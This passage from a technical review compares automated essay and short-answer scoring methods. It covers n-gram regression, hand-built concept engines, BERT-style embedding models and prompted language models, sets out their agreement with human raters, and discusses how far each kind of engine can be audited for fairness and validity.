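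The example also shows why individual weights can be hard to interpret. The columns for "heat traps" and "traps carbon" are duplicates, because both sequences occur in C and nowhere else. Only the sum of their weights affects the scores. Suppose that this sum has to be −2:

| Weight of "heat traps" | Weight of "traps carbon" | Effect on C's score | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
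| 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| +8 | −10 | −2 | 164 |

All four models give the same score to every answer that contains both phrases or neither. But someone who saw only the +8 would conclude that the engine rewards students for writing that heat traps carbon dioxide. Ridge regression splits the weight equally because that minimizes its penalty, the sum of squared weights, so the equal split is no evidence that the two phrases matter equally. Duplicate features are common in real samples. An unusual word that appears in one answer can create many of them, one for each character sequence that no other answer contains. This limits what people can learn by auditing the weights.

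Many content engines use support vector regression instead. It also penalises large weights, but it ignores errors smaller than a tolerance set by the developer, for example a tenth of a point. Beyond the tolerance, the penalty rises in proportion to the error rather than its square, so one badly misjudged answer has less influence than it would in ridge regression. The final model depends only on the training answers whose errors are at or beyond the tolerance, called support vectors. *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance* (Heilman and Madnani, 2015) used this method with words, word pairs and length bins on 44 questions, each with between 359 and 2,633 training answers.

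A common variant compares whole answers instead of giving each sequence a weight. It calculates how similar a new answer is to each support vector, multiplies each similarity by a fitted number and adds up the results. Two answers are less similar the more features they differ on, so if answers B and C each differ from answer A on four features, they are equally similar to A. This variant can represent combinations of features, such as "not" together with "true", but it has no list of word weights to read. Madnani and colleagues found that tuning its settings cut its average squared error from 0.72 to 0.34.

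Neither method can make phrases from one question informative about another. Wan, Crossley and colleagues (2021), in *A Differential N-gram Use Measure for Automated Essay Scoring*, combined n-grams into a single measure without fitting a weight to each. They gave every sequence i the value

dᵢ = log(fᵢₕ / Fₕ) − log(fᵢₗ / Fₗ)

where fᵢₕ and fᵢₗ are the number of times it occurs in high-scoring and low-scoring essays, and Fₕ and Fₗ are the total counts for each group. A sequence that makes up 20 in every 10,000 in strong essays and 5 in every 10,000 in weak ones gets log 4, or about 1.39. A sequence that is equally common in both gets 0. The essay's score is the average of these values.

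With three-word sequences, this score correlated at .91 with human ratings on the 5,852 persuasive essays the counts came from, but at only .11 on 480 TOEFL essays. With single words, the correlation fell from .85 to .24. The TOEFL essays had different prompts and non-native writers, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to overfitting. Overfitting would explain the sharper fall for three-word sequences, since most of them are rare and their values depend on a handful of essays.

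### From expert-written concepts to generic word sequences

The rules of grammar are the same in every essay, so one set of features can serve a whole writing test. A content rubric, however, lists the ideas that answer one question. The coal question requires students to relate carbon dioxide and heat correctly, and the next question may be about photosynthesis. No general rate or index would show whether a student had the right ideas for both. Madnani and colleagues note that content scoring therefore generally needs a separate model for each question.

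ETS's earlier content engine, c-rater, relied on people to describe the ideas it looked for. Sukkarieh and Blackmore (2009), in *c-rater*, explain how it worked. Each question had a list of concepts, such as "carbon dioxide traps heat" in the coal example. A model builder wrote sentences that expressed each concept in different ways, marked the essential words and listed acceptable substitutes, such as "holds" for "traps". The program corrected the spelling in a student's answer, parsed each sentence, worked out what the pronouns referred to and reduced words to their basic forms. A component called Goldmap then estimated the probability that a sentence in the answer expressed the concept, and counted 0.5 or more as a match. A scoring rule turned the matched concepts into points.

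Goldmap checked for missing words, negation and words in the wrong grammatical role. In an example from Sukkarieh and Blackmore, the model sentence was "Peter threw the ball" and a student wrote, with misspellings, that Peter was thrown by the ball. The response contained every required word, but the roles conflicted, and Goldmap assigned a probability of only 0.37. The same checks target the errors in answers B and C. An n-gram model has no such rules, and it penalises a negation or a reversal only if similar wording received low ratings in the training sample.

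The c-rater method also made it possible to tell students which concepts they had got right, but building a model by hand took 12 hours per question on average, according to Sukkarieh and Stoyanchev (2009) in *Automating Model Building in c-rater*. They automated this step by having raters highlight the part of each answer that expressed a concept and using the highlighted passages as the model sentences. Rating about 200 answers this way took three and a half hours, compared with three hours for ordinary overall scores, and the resulting models were about as accurate as the handmade ones.

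More complex rubrics were still difficult. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, needed eight months and a team of seven to apply c-rater to four science questions. Their first lists had 12 to 18 concepts per question, and human raters could not apply them consistently (QWK between raters was about .33 to .52). The team reduced the lists to 6 to 10 concepts.

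One question asked which of three spoons in hot water would feel hottest, and why. Its final rubric had six concepts, and the idea that metal heats up fastest had 15 accepted wordings. Even lists this long were incomplete. On another question, a student wrote that animals "bite" plants, and c-rater didn't count this as eating because nobody had listed the word. It also had trouble distinguishing the correct idea that carbon dioxide makes the climate warmer from the mistaken idea that carbon dioxide is warm.

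A public competition in 2012 suggested that much of this work was avoidable. *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (Higgins, Brew and colleagues, 2014) describes how 256 teams had about nine weeks to build models for ten short-answer questions. The winner wrote patterns by hand for many of the key concepts and combined them with word features. The other four prize-winning entries finished close behind using mainly words, word sequences and character sequences. They used stacking, in which several simple models each predict the score and another model combines their predictions.

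Higgins and colleagues then tested whether grammatical relations could help without manual work on individual questions. For each question, their program took the 1,000 most frequent triples in the training answers and fitted models to them, which gave a small improvement. They also argued for including such features on validity grounds. If an engine rewards only vocabulary, students can learn to produce the right words without connecting them correctly, and teachers may start to prepare them to do this.

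ETS's later content engine combined these elements. Evanini, Mulholland and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Using an Automated Content Scoring System for Spoken CALL Responses*. Its features are character sequences, words and word pairs, grammatical triples and length, much the same as those in Madnani and colleagues' study. They applied it to short spoken answers from German-speaking learners of English, where 44 of the 413 prompts had only one training response. They could not train a separate model for each prompt, so they fitted one model to all the prompts and tried adding a feature to identify each one. Testing programmes with few rated answers per question face the same problem.

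### From tokens to an embedding

An n-gram model can connect "traps heat" with "keeps warmth in" only if the rated answers contain both. A language model can connect them even without both in the rated answers, because it has learned much about which words occur in similar contexts from large amounts of text. BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018, illustrates how an embedding engine scores answer B, "carbon dioxide never traps heat".

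BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words such as "carbon" are usually single tokens, and a misspelling such as "dioxyde" becomes several shorter pieces. BERT also adds a special marker at the beginning. It then looks up a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the standard version) for each token and adds information about the token's position.

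The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how much each token contributes to every other token's new vector. If "never" contributes heavily to the vector for "traps", that vector will differ from the one for "traps" in answer A. After several layers, each vector depends on the whole sentence, so it is called a contextual vector.

The engine now has one vector per token and needs one for the whole answer. This step is called pooling. Suppose there were only two tokens, with vectors of three numbers each:

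| | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Token 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Either of the last two rows could serve as the embedding of the text. The vector of the marker at the beginning could too, because by the final layer it also contains information from all the other tokens.

Finally, a regression head turns the embedding into a score. The simplest head is another weighted sum, with a constant and one weight for each of the 768 entries, all fitted to human ratings. In *An empirical investigation of neural methods for content scoring of science explanations*, Riordan, Bichler and colleagues (2020) passed the vector of BERT's opening marker through a nonlinear layer to get a score. They compared this model with an n-gram model and an older neural network on the same science answers.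 The older network started with a fixed vector of 100 numbers for each word, processed the sentence in both directions and combined the results by taking maximums.

The two "because" sentences that had identical rows in the n-gram table have different embeddings, since BERT uses position and context, so a head can give them different scores. But nobody can say which of the 768 numbers represents the direction of cause. If we rotated the embedding, so that every new entry mixed all the old ones, and rotated the head's weights in the same way, the scores would not change. The sum of squared weights would also stay the same, so a ridge penalty would not favour either version.

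### Frozen and fine-tuned models

Developers can leave the language model unchanged and fit only the head. These frozen embeddings do not depend on the human ratings, and the head is an ordinary regression. With BERT, the head has 769 weights, including the constant. That is still more than the 359 training answers for one of Heilman and Madnani's questions, so the regression would need a penalty too.

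Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, applied this approach to essays with much larger language models. One of them, Llama 2, has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. Each attention head, which is separate from the regression head, produces a vector of 128 numbers. Chi and colleagues gave the model the essay question, the essay and an instruction to evaluate it, and recorded these vectors at the last token. They used ridge regression, with λ = 0.01, to predict the human ratings from each of the 1,024 vectors separately, and tested the predictions on essays answering a question that was not in the training data.

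Some attention heads predicted the ratings well, which suggests that the frozen model represents something related to essay quality. A simple weighted sum also worked better than a small neural network. But Chi and colleagues selected the best attention head by its performance on the test essays, so the reported agreement is higher than users could expect if they had to choose a head in advance. They acknowledge that their comparison with earlier systems does not show that their method is better.

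The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer also adjusts the language model itself. The program repeatedly scores a small batch of responses, calculates how far the scores are from the human ratings and changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The ratings therefore affect both the entries of the embedding and how the engine combines them. Two training runs that start from different random weights in the head usually produce somewhat different models, whereas ridge regression on the same frozen embeddings always produces the same model.

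Reports do not always make clear whether the researchers fine-tuned the model or kept it frozen. Riordan and colleagues say they fine-tuned BERT, but they describe fine-tuning as training the weights of the added layer, which would normally mean that BERT itself stayed frozen.

Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, fine-tuned five models with between 110 and 183 million parameters. Most of these models had a head with one output for each possible score instead of a single number. They also fine-tuned a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. Adjusting all of its weights would have taken too much computing power, so they kept them fixed and trained small sets of additional weights, called adapters.

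The approaches differ greatly in how many numbers developers fit to the human ratings:

| Approach | Features per response | Weights fitted to ratings |
|---|---|---|
| E-rater V.2 | 10 | About 10 |
| N-grams with a weighted sum, as in Madnani and colleagues | About 46,000 | About 46,000 |
| One Llama 2 attention head, frozen | 128 | 128 |
| Standard BERT, frozen | 768 | 769 |
| Standard BERT, fine-tuned | 768 | About 110 million |

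Even in the frozen models, the features depend on millions or billions of parameters that the scoring engine's developer did not choose and cannot easily inspect.

Many of these models can also process only a limited length of text. The limit for BERT and several of its successors is 512 tokens, and developers often cut off the rest. The ninth-grade essays that Ormerod and Kehat used for training averaged 426 words, and a word can take up more than one token, so many essays were too long. If a student's conclusion is cut off, it cannot affect the score. Ormerod and Kehat argue that such a model can hardly be said to represent the rubric's criteria for organisation, even if it agrees well with raters. Newer models avoid the problem by accepting several thousand tokens.

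### What designers gain

The most obvious gain from n-gram and embedding models is that designers don't have to list 15 ways of saying that metal heats up quickly, or decide how to measure the quality of an explanation. Casabianca and colleagues contrast this with construct-based engines, for which specialists have to design each feature and connect it to the rubric. Much of the remaining work is collecting human ratings. Riordan and colleagues trained a separate model for every question and had between 994 and 1,740 rated answers for each question's overall score. Heilman and Madnani found that each doubling of the training sample raised an n-gram model's QWK by .02 to .05.

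The more important gain for validity is access to content, which e-rater's features largely miss. N-grams give some information about what a student claimed, but only if the wording appeared in the training sample. Embeddings extend this to new wording. "The gas keeps warmth in" shares no words with "carbon dioxide traps heat", but a language model may well give them similar embeddings. The same property can cause errors, because words with opposite meanings also occur in similar contexts. "Carbon dioxide releases heat" may have an embedding close to that of the correct answer, and the head will give it a low score only if it has learned to distinguish the two from the ratings in the training sample.

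## Which kind of model agrees better with human raters?

Scores from n-gram and embedding models can depend on what a student claims, so they should match human ratings better than scores from a handful of rubric-linked features. The evidence for this is stronger for short answers about content than for essays. Several large differences in published results come from the test, the training method or a weak baseline, and have little to do with how transparent the models are.

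### Essays

In *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared models on 17,307 argumentative essays, scored from 1 to 6, from a 2024 Kaggle competition. They tested each model on 1,731 essays not used to train it, and again on Kaggle's unpublished test set. Their single models were encoders, language models like BERT that turn a text into embeddings. The table shows each model's QWK with the human scores.

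| Model | Own test set | Kaggle test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | .760 | .767 |
| RoBERTa | .760 | .793 |
| DeBERTaV3 | .790 | .784 |
| BERT embeddings with boosted trees | .781 | .735 |
| Combined embeddings from several encoders | .815 | .807 |
| Linguistic features with a voting ensemble | .822 | .840 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The voting ensemble in the last row combines two boosted-tree programs with a neural network.

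The best model therefore used no embeddings, but it was not construct-based either, because it combined n-gram features with others such as spelling errors and the lengths of words, sentences and paragraphs. The n-gram features were counts of the individual words in each essay, both raw and weighted by rarity. Wang and colleagues did not test the ensemble without these counts, so we cannot tell how much of the .822 came from features that correspond to rubric criteria. Even the interpretable features pass through hundreds of trees and a vote, so no one could calculate a score by hand, which is possible with e-rater's weights.

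The 512-token limit also disadvantaged the single encoders, since about one essay in six had more than 500 words and the linguistic features came from the full text. But encoders that accept longer texts did no better, so truncation may not be the main problem, and the training method probably mattered more. The top five entries on Kaggle's public leaderboard scored between .827 and .833. One of them combined five versions of a large DeBERTa model, trained in two stages, with hand-designed features. On this evidence, a carefully trained system built on embeddings performs about as well as the feature ensemble, and a single encoder with standard settings performs worse than both.

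None of this tests a small set of construct-based features against a fine-tuned encoder on the same essays.

### Short answers about content

Riordan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2020, using four science questions for middle-school students. Their n-gram model used only single words and word pairs. In a companion study, they scored the same questions with an ETS engine that also uses character sequences and grammatical relations. The table compares the two sets of results on the rubric that rewards students for linking ideas to evidence.

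| Question | Words and word pairs | Fuller n-gram engine | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | .705 | .761 | .773 |
| Photosynthesis | .785 | .793 | .825 |
| Solar ovens | .669 | .739 | .713 |
| Thermodynamics | .616 | .646 | .679 |
| Average | .694 | .735 | .747 |

BERT's agreement with human raters is on average about .05 higher than the simple n-gram model's but about .01 higher than the fuller engine's, and on the solar oven question it is lower than the fuller engine's. Most of BERT's apparent benefit therefore came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

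BERT still agreed better with human raters than the fuller engine did, by about .03 on average, on eight narrower scores for particular science ideas and practices. Most of these scores had only about 550 to 600 rated answers, and Riordan and colleagues suggest that what BERT learned from other text made up for the small samples.

One of the narrower scores also shows how QWK can mislead. For science ideas in the thermodynamics question, the simple n-gram model's predictions correlated at .50 with the human scores, but its QWK was zero. About 80 per cent of students had received the lowest score. The model's predictions probably stayed so close to that score that they all rounded to it, which removed the information they held about which answers were better. When every answer gets the same score, the scores have no covariance with the ratings, so QWK is zero. The same effect appears in milder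 form in the main results, where BERT's average lead over the simple model is about .05 in QWK but only about .03 in correlation.

More recent models have been less of an advance than one might expect. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models on rated answers to the ten short-answer questions from the 2012 competition and compared them with their own readable system, AnalyticScore. It uses GPT-4.1 to extract about 15 propositions from students' answers to each question. Another language model then labels whether each answer contains a full paraphrase of each proposition, a partial one or none. A regression fitted to human ratings gives each label a weight and adds up the weights.

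| QWK | All ten questions | Science | Informational reading | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | .88 | .93 | .79 | .91 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned, with rubric | .78 | .82 | .76 | .68 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | .75 | .79 | .74 | .69 |
| AnalyticScore | .72 | .78 | .68 | .60 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted with examples | .63 | .67 | .68 | .45 |

The best fine-tuned model is opaque, but it agrees with human raters more closely than the readable system does, by .06 overall, .04 in science and .08 in both kinds of reading. Readable features also vary widely in quality. AutoSAS, an older engine with engineered linguistic features, reached only .56 on the same questions.

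According to Higgins and colleagues, the leading entry on the 2012 competition's public leaderboard reached .772, six years before BERT appeared. That figure is somewhat inflated, because teams could submit predictions twice a day for two months and adjust their models to the leaderboard. Still, the .78 from 2025 is only slightly higher. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) likewise found that fine-tuned generative models were comparable to BERT on these questions overall, although they set new highs on the two literature questions.

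Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, analysed 890 published results for the same ten questions. Agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions, and GPT-style models, which predict one token after another, did worse than encoders. The abstract gives the second difference as 0.37, which readers could mistake for a drop in QWK. Hardy's regression used a transformed QWK, z = ½ log[(1 + QWK)/(1 − QWK)], and the difference on that scale was about 0.39. This would lower a QWK of .75 to about .52, a drop of .23. In another version of the analysis, the estimate was much smaller and not clearly different from zero, and Hardy advises readers to rely only on its direction. The training method may be part of the explanation, since in Kim and colleagues' direct comparison, fine-tuned Llama models, which are GPT-style, did at least as well as BERT.

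Hardy also found that models did not reliably do better on the questions where raters agreed most. In Kim and colleagues' results, raters agreed at .96 on one literature question, but the best model reached only .72. On an informational reading question where raters agreed at only .75, the best model reached .77. The average gap of .10 between people and machines therefore includes some questions on which the models do about as well as raters and others on which they do much worse.

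All the fine-tuned models in Kim and colleagues' comparison needed rated answers to the question being scored. *Alice* (2026), a German benchmark for short-answer scoring, offers some evidence that one model can score answers to several questions if it is also given the rubric. On the 2012 questions, its joint models were competitive with systems trained separately for each question.

### Prompted models

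In a demonstration, ETS researchers compared e-rater with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on responses to three ETS tests, including Praxis, a test for prospective teachers.

| Test | E-rater and human rating | GPT-4 and human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | .88 | .76 |
| Praxis | .84 | .67 |
| TOEFL | .60 | .55 |

E-rater agreed with human raters better than GPT-4 did on every test. This is a fair comparison of two available ways to score an essay, but it is weak evidence about features versus embeddings, because only e-rater had been trained on human ratings. Agreement also depended more on the test than on the engine. E-rater's QWK varied by .28 between tests, while its lead over GPT-4 was never more than .17. Averaging scores improved agreement further, as expected when their errors partly cancel out.

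The demonstration's text gives a total of 1,581 responses, but the counts in its table do not add up to that number, so the precision of the separate figures is uncertain.

In *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning* (2025), Kim, Mozer and colleagues also found that conventional machine learning consistently predicted writing quality better than large language models did. Both results involve models that are now old. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), GPT-5 reached a QWK of .831 with human scores on American school science tests, and a PRMSE, which allows for rater error, of .854. Its score was identical to the human score 58 per cent of the time. That QWK is well above GPT-4.1's .67 on the 2012 science questions, but the questions, rubrics and instructions all differed, so the newer model may explain only part of the improvement.

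A model that agrees well with human raters on one set of questions may not do so elsewhere. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on work from three British universities. Agreement with human markers was moderate and varied between universities, and no model was best throughout.

### Prompts that were not in the training data

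If n-gram and embedding models agree with human raters partly because they learn vocabulary specific to a prompt, their agreement should fall more than that of construct-based models when the prompt changes. For example, a model may have learned to give higher scores for "curriculum" in essays about the school year, but that word won't help it score essays about censorship.

Most research on this uses ASAP, a public collection of essays on eight prompts, also from a 2012 competition. Researchers usually train a model on seven prompts and test it on the eighth. Chi and colleagues list six earlier systems tested this way, whose average QWK for overall essay quality was between .66 and .68. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (Chakravarty, 2025) reports .87 for a language model trained separately for each prompt and given extra information such as essay length. The studies differ in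 other ways, but a gap of about .19 is far larger than the differences between good models on familiar prompts.

Differences in vocabulary explain only part of that loss. Some ASAP prompts ask for a personal opinion or a story, while others ask for a response to a source text. Their score scales also differ. Applying a model to a new prompt therefore changes the task and the scoring standards as well as the vocabulary.

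*Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring* (Li and Ng, 2024) gives the strongest support for designed features. Li and Ng replaced the complex neural networks of earlier work with a simple network that takes features as input, and matched or exceeded the best published results on unseen ASAP prompts. This fits the expectation that measures with the same meaning on every prompt should transfer best.

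Frozen language models may transfer well too. Chi and colleagues used vectors from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and reached .71 for overall quality. The best earlier system reached .68, but Chi and colleagues chose the attention head on the test essays, which may account for some or all of the difference. When they left one prompt out of the training data for a Llama 2 model, its average QWK on another prompt rose by about 6 per cent. Adding rated essays can therefore make a model worse if they come from a task unlike the one it has to score.

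In *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, Li and Ng (2026) note that researchers have done little to analyse why the best systems for new prompts work. They tested a method that also lets a model learn from unrated essays on the new prompt. A teacher could use this method without first marking a training sample.

Some high agreement figures for language models come from tests that do not measure transfer to new prompts. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that one QWK of .81, for fine-tuned GPT models on TOEFL essays, came from test essays on the same eight prompts as the training essays. The scores also had only three levels.

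### What a difference of .02 is worth

The definition of QWK makes it possible to convert a difference into points. Suppose that human and machine scores have the same mean and that both have a standard deviation of one point. The average squared difference between them is then

2 × (1 − QWK)

This is 0.40 at a QWK of .80 and 0.36 at .82. If no score is off by more than one point, the first engine disagrees with the rater on 40 of every 100 essays and the second on 36. For a large testing programme, four fewer disagreements per 100 essays is a meaningful improvement, provided that the difference is real.

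Many published differences of this size could be due to chance. A rough standard error for a correlation r based on n essays is (1 − r²)/√n, and QWK behaves similarly. For Wang and colleagues' 1,731 test essays and a QWK of .82, the standard error is about .008, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about ±.015. Their feature ensemble's lead of .007 over the combined embeddings would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but its lead of .033 on the Kaggle test set makes the advantage more credible. Smaller samples have much wider margins. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, a difference of .010 between marking methods on 364 assignments had a 95 per cent interval from −.041 to .055.

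That margin covers only chance variation in which essays end up in the test sample. Changing the test set shifted the result for one of Wang and colleagues' models by .046 and changed which single encoder came first. Adding character sequences and grammatical relations raised the average for Riordan and colleagues' n-gram models by .04. A developer who sees a lead of .02 for an opaque model should therefore check whether the alternative was developed with equal effort.

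*Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021) reports agreement between human raters of .62 to .85 on the eight ASAP prompts. Chakravarty's average of .87 is higher than all of these values, but that does not mean the model scores essays better than people do, because its target is the final score, which for some prompts is the sum of two ratings and so contains less random error than either rating alone. Once an engine agrees with raters this well, a further gain of .02 may come from scoring the writing more accurately or from reproducing the raters' habits more closely, such as a preference for long essays, and QWK cannot distinguish between the two.

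A consistent lead of .02 on large samples is a good reason to choose between two models that are equally open to inspection, but a weak reason to give up a model whose features people can check. The .06 gap between Kim and colleagues' readable system and their best fine-tuned model is a stronger reason, because on the same assumptions it amounts to 12 more one-point disagreements in every 100 answers.

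## What can be checked in each kind of model, and what replaces the checks that are lost?

Choosing features that people can check over closer agreement with raters makes sense only if the checks find faults that agreement figures miss. To audit a construct-based engine, reviewers match its features to the rubric, judge the weights, test whether any feature works differently for equally able groups, and explain scores that test takers dispute. They can try the same steps on an n-gram or embedding engine, but the steps soon become difficult.

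### Auditing a construct-based engine

McCaffrey and colleagues use a fictitious admissions test as an example. Its summary rubric defines a 3 as "obviously flawed" writing that still shows competence in conveying meaning, and none of its five levels mentions grammar, organisation or vocabulary. To link a feature to the rubric, auditors therefore need the more detailed scoring guidelines and research on what influences readers' judgments. They might argue, for example, that faulty verb forms make a writer's meaning harder to follow. They also have to look for criteria that no feature covers. The programme in the example is considering a new feature that tracks related words through an essay as a measure of coherence, which would narrow one such gap.

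Experts then judge whether the weights are reasonable. In the example, organisation and development have much larger weights than word choice and word length, which suits a task in which applicants must build an argument. The programme also keeps each weight in the right direction by using non-negative least squares, a form of regression that sets a weight to zero if it would otherwise be negative. This safeguard works because developers know which direction is right for each feature, for instance that more grammar errors should never raise a score.

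Even with sensible weights, an engine may not combine features as raters would. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated why e-rater's average GRE essay scores differed from raters' for some demographic groups. Raters appeared to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might give no more than a 3 to an essay without a clear position, but in a weighted sum, good grammar can make up for the missing position.

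The group test is called differential feature functioning. Test developers already check questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, applied the idea to e-rater's features and looked at gender differences. In a simple version, auditors compare two groups' average values on a feature among essays with the same human rating. They then average the differences over the rating levels:

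D = Σ nₛ (x̄₁ₛ − x̄₂ₛ) / Σ nₛ

Here s is the rating level, nₛ is the number of group 1's essays at that level, and x̄₁ₛ and x̄₂ₛ are the two groups' average feature values there. The invented figures below are for the mechanics feature, where higher values mean fewer errors.

| Human rating | Essays in group 1 | Group 1 average | Group 2 average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
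| 3 | 200 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 100 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

D is −110/400, or about −0.28 standard deviations. In the earlier e-rater example, mechanics had a weight of 0.10 and each unit of the weighted sum was worth 2 points. The gap would therefore lower group 1's average score by about 0.06 points. The same gap in organisation, which had a weight of 0.35, would lower it by about 0.19 points.

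A gap like this gives auditors a reason to read a particular set of essays, where they might find that the program counts British spellings as errors. It does not prove that the feature is unfair, because Group 1 may really make more spelling mistakes and earn the same ratings through better ideas. The test also relies on human ratings to identify equally able writers, so it can miss a bias that the raters and the feature share.

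Finally, suppose an applicant disputes a score. In the same worked example, an essay that would otherwise have earned a 5 received a 4 because it had no conclusion. An applicant who received that 4 could point to the last paragraph as the conclusion, and a reviewer could look up how the program had labelled it. If the program had mistaken the conclusion for a supporting idea, the reviewer could correct the label and recalculate the score.

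### The same audit on word sequences

McCaffrey and colleagues' other fictitious example is a school social studies test scored by an n-gram engine. The rubric for one question gives 2 points for accurately presenting two pieces of evidence, 1 point for one piece and 0 for none. A few features record whether an answer contains a keyword such as "Declaration of Independence", and auditors can match these to the evidence that the question requires. But a keyword does not show that the evidence is accurate, since an answer that wrongly places the signing in Boston can also contain it. The other features come from character sequences, words, grammatical relations and length, and nobody chose them for this question. An auditor who finds "was signed" or "ndep" in the list cannot match it to a line of the rubric.

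Experts find the weights just as hard to judge. They may have a view on whether organisation should count for more than word length, but not on whether "in the" should add 0.03 to a score or subtract 0.02. Developers also have no good reason to rule out negative weights, because for most sequences nobody knows whether the weight should be positive or negative. There are also too many weights to read. Madnani and colleagues' content models had about 46,000 features per question, which would take a reviewer about 128 hours at ten seconds each.

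Reviewers can save time by reading only the largest weights. This can expose an obvious fault, such as a large weight on the name of a school, but it can miss a strong influence spread over many features. For example, the word "photosynthesis" contains 46 different sequences of two to five characters. Ridge regression tends to divide the weight among them, so each may look negligible even if together they largely decide the score.

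The group test flags too many features. Even if no feature behaved differently between groups, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would flag about 2,300 of 46,000 features. A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms, but it also misses real differences in sequences that few responses contain. Auditors can combine related features, such as all the sequences typical of one regional spelling, but then they have to know in advance which patterns to look for.

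When a score is disputed, the engine's developer can show exactly how it was calculated but cannot give a good reason for it. With the ridge weights fitted to the coal question, "carbon dioxide traps heat" scored 1.46 and the equally correct "carbon dioxide in the air traps heat" scored 0.91. The whole difference comes from one feature, because "dioxide" does not stand directly before "traps" in the longer answer. The rubric has no rule about neighbouring words, so a teacher could not offer this explanation to the student as a justification.

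The explanation is much longer for a real answer. An answer with 50 words and 280 characters contains about 1,200 features (words, word pairs and character sequences), counting repeats. Most contribute very little to the score, and many are overlapping pieces of the same words, so a person can read each feature and still not understand why the answer received its score.

### The same audit on embeddings

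With an embedding engine, auditors cannot match features to the rubric and experts cannot review the weights, because the embedding's entries have no interpretable meaning. The group test may be more promising, since auditors can compare averages without knowing what the numbers mean.

Suppose the engine has a simple regression head with weights w₁ to w₇₆₈. Let d₁ to d₇₆₈ be the differences between two groups' average entries among essays with the same human rating. The effect on the score is

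w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₇₆₈d₇₆₈

which is simply the difference between the groups' average machine scores. Rotating the embedding and the weights together, which leaves every score unchanged, also leaves this sum unchanged but alters the individual differences. With a suitable rotation, the whole difference between the groups would appear in one entry and the other 767 would show none. A gap in the 200th entry therefore reveals nothing about where a score difference comes from.

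Auditors can still compare the groups' final scores, as they can for any engine. They might find that one group receives 0.2 points less than another for essays with the same human rating. But they would not know whether spelling, sentence length or choice of topic caused the gap, so the developer would not know what to repair. They could also miss faults that cancel out. If a construct-based engine unfairly took 0.2 points from a group for organisation and unfairly gave it 0.2 for vocabulary, the final scores would show no gap, but the feature-by-feature test could reveal both errors.

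A disputed score is exactly the sum of a constant and 768 products, each an embedding entry multiplied by its weight. These products do not help the person who received the score understand the reason for it.

### How much do named features reveal?

In practice, construct-based engines are harder to audit than these examples suggest. Weights can mislead even when there are only two of them. Suppose that an engine uses organisation and essay length, both standardised, and that the two features correlate at 0.8 with each other. Organisation correlates at 0.60 with human ratings and length at 0.70. Regression then gives these weights:

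organisation: (0.60 − 0.8 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.11

length: (0.70 − 0.8 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.61

Organisation on its own predicts the ratings almost as well as length does, but an expert who saw only the weights would conclude that it hardly matters. In another sample, where organisation's correlation with the ratings was 0.54, its weight would be −0.06, and non-negative least squares would remove it. This ambiguity is milder than the one in n-gram weights and easier to notice, because ten features have only 45 pairwise correlations, while 46,000 features have more than a billion.

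Named features also depend on components that are harder to understand than the features' names. *An Investigation of the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine's Grammar, Usage, Mechanics* (Chen, Zhang and Bejar, 2017) describes how e-rater extracts microfeatures from an essay and combines them into macrofeatures such as grammar. One of the newer e-rater features that McCaffrey and colleagues list uses the probability that a writer has chosen the correct preposition. That probability is a statistical estimate and can be wrong.

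Auditors therefore need evidence that each feature measures what its name implies, such as a comparison of its values with experts' annotations of the same texts. If annotators mark 200 grammar errors and the program flags 100 passages, 80 of them correctly, then a fifth of its flags are wrong and it misses 120 errors. Such a feature could still help to predict ratings, but it would not be a full count of grammar errors. Annotators can check this feature because "grammar" has a meaning outside the engine, but they could not check an entry in an embedding this way because it has no such meaning to guide their marking.

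A vendor may also keep its features and weights secret. A school that buys a construct-based engine on those terms can inspect no more of it than of a neural network, whereas anyone can read an n-gram model's weights if the developer has published them. Buyers who pay for readable features need a contract that gives them or an independent auditor access to those features.

### Substitutes for the lost checks

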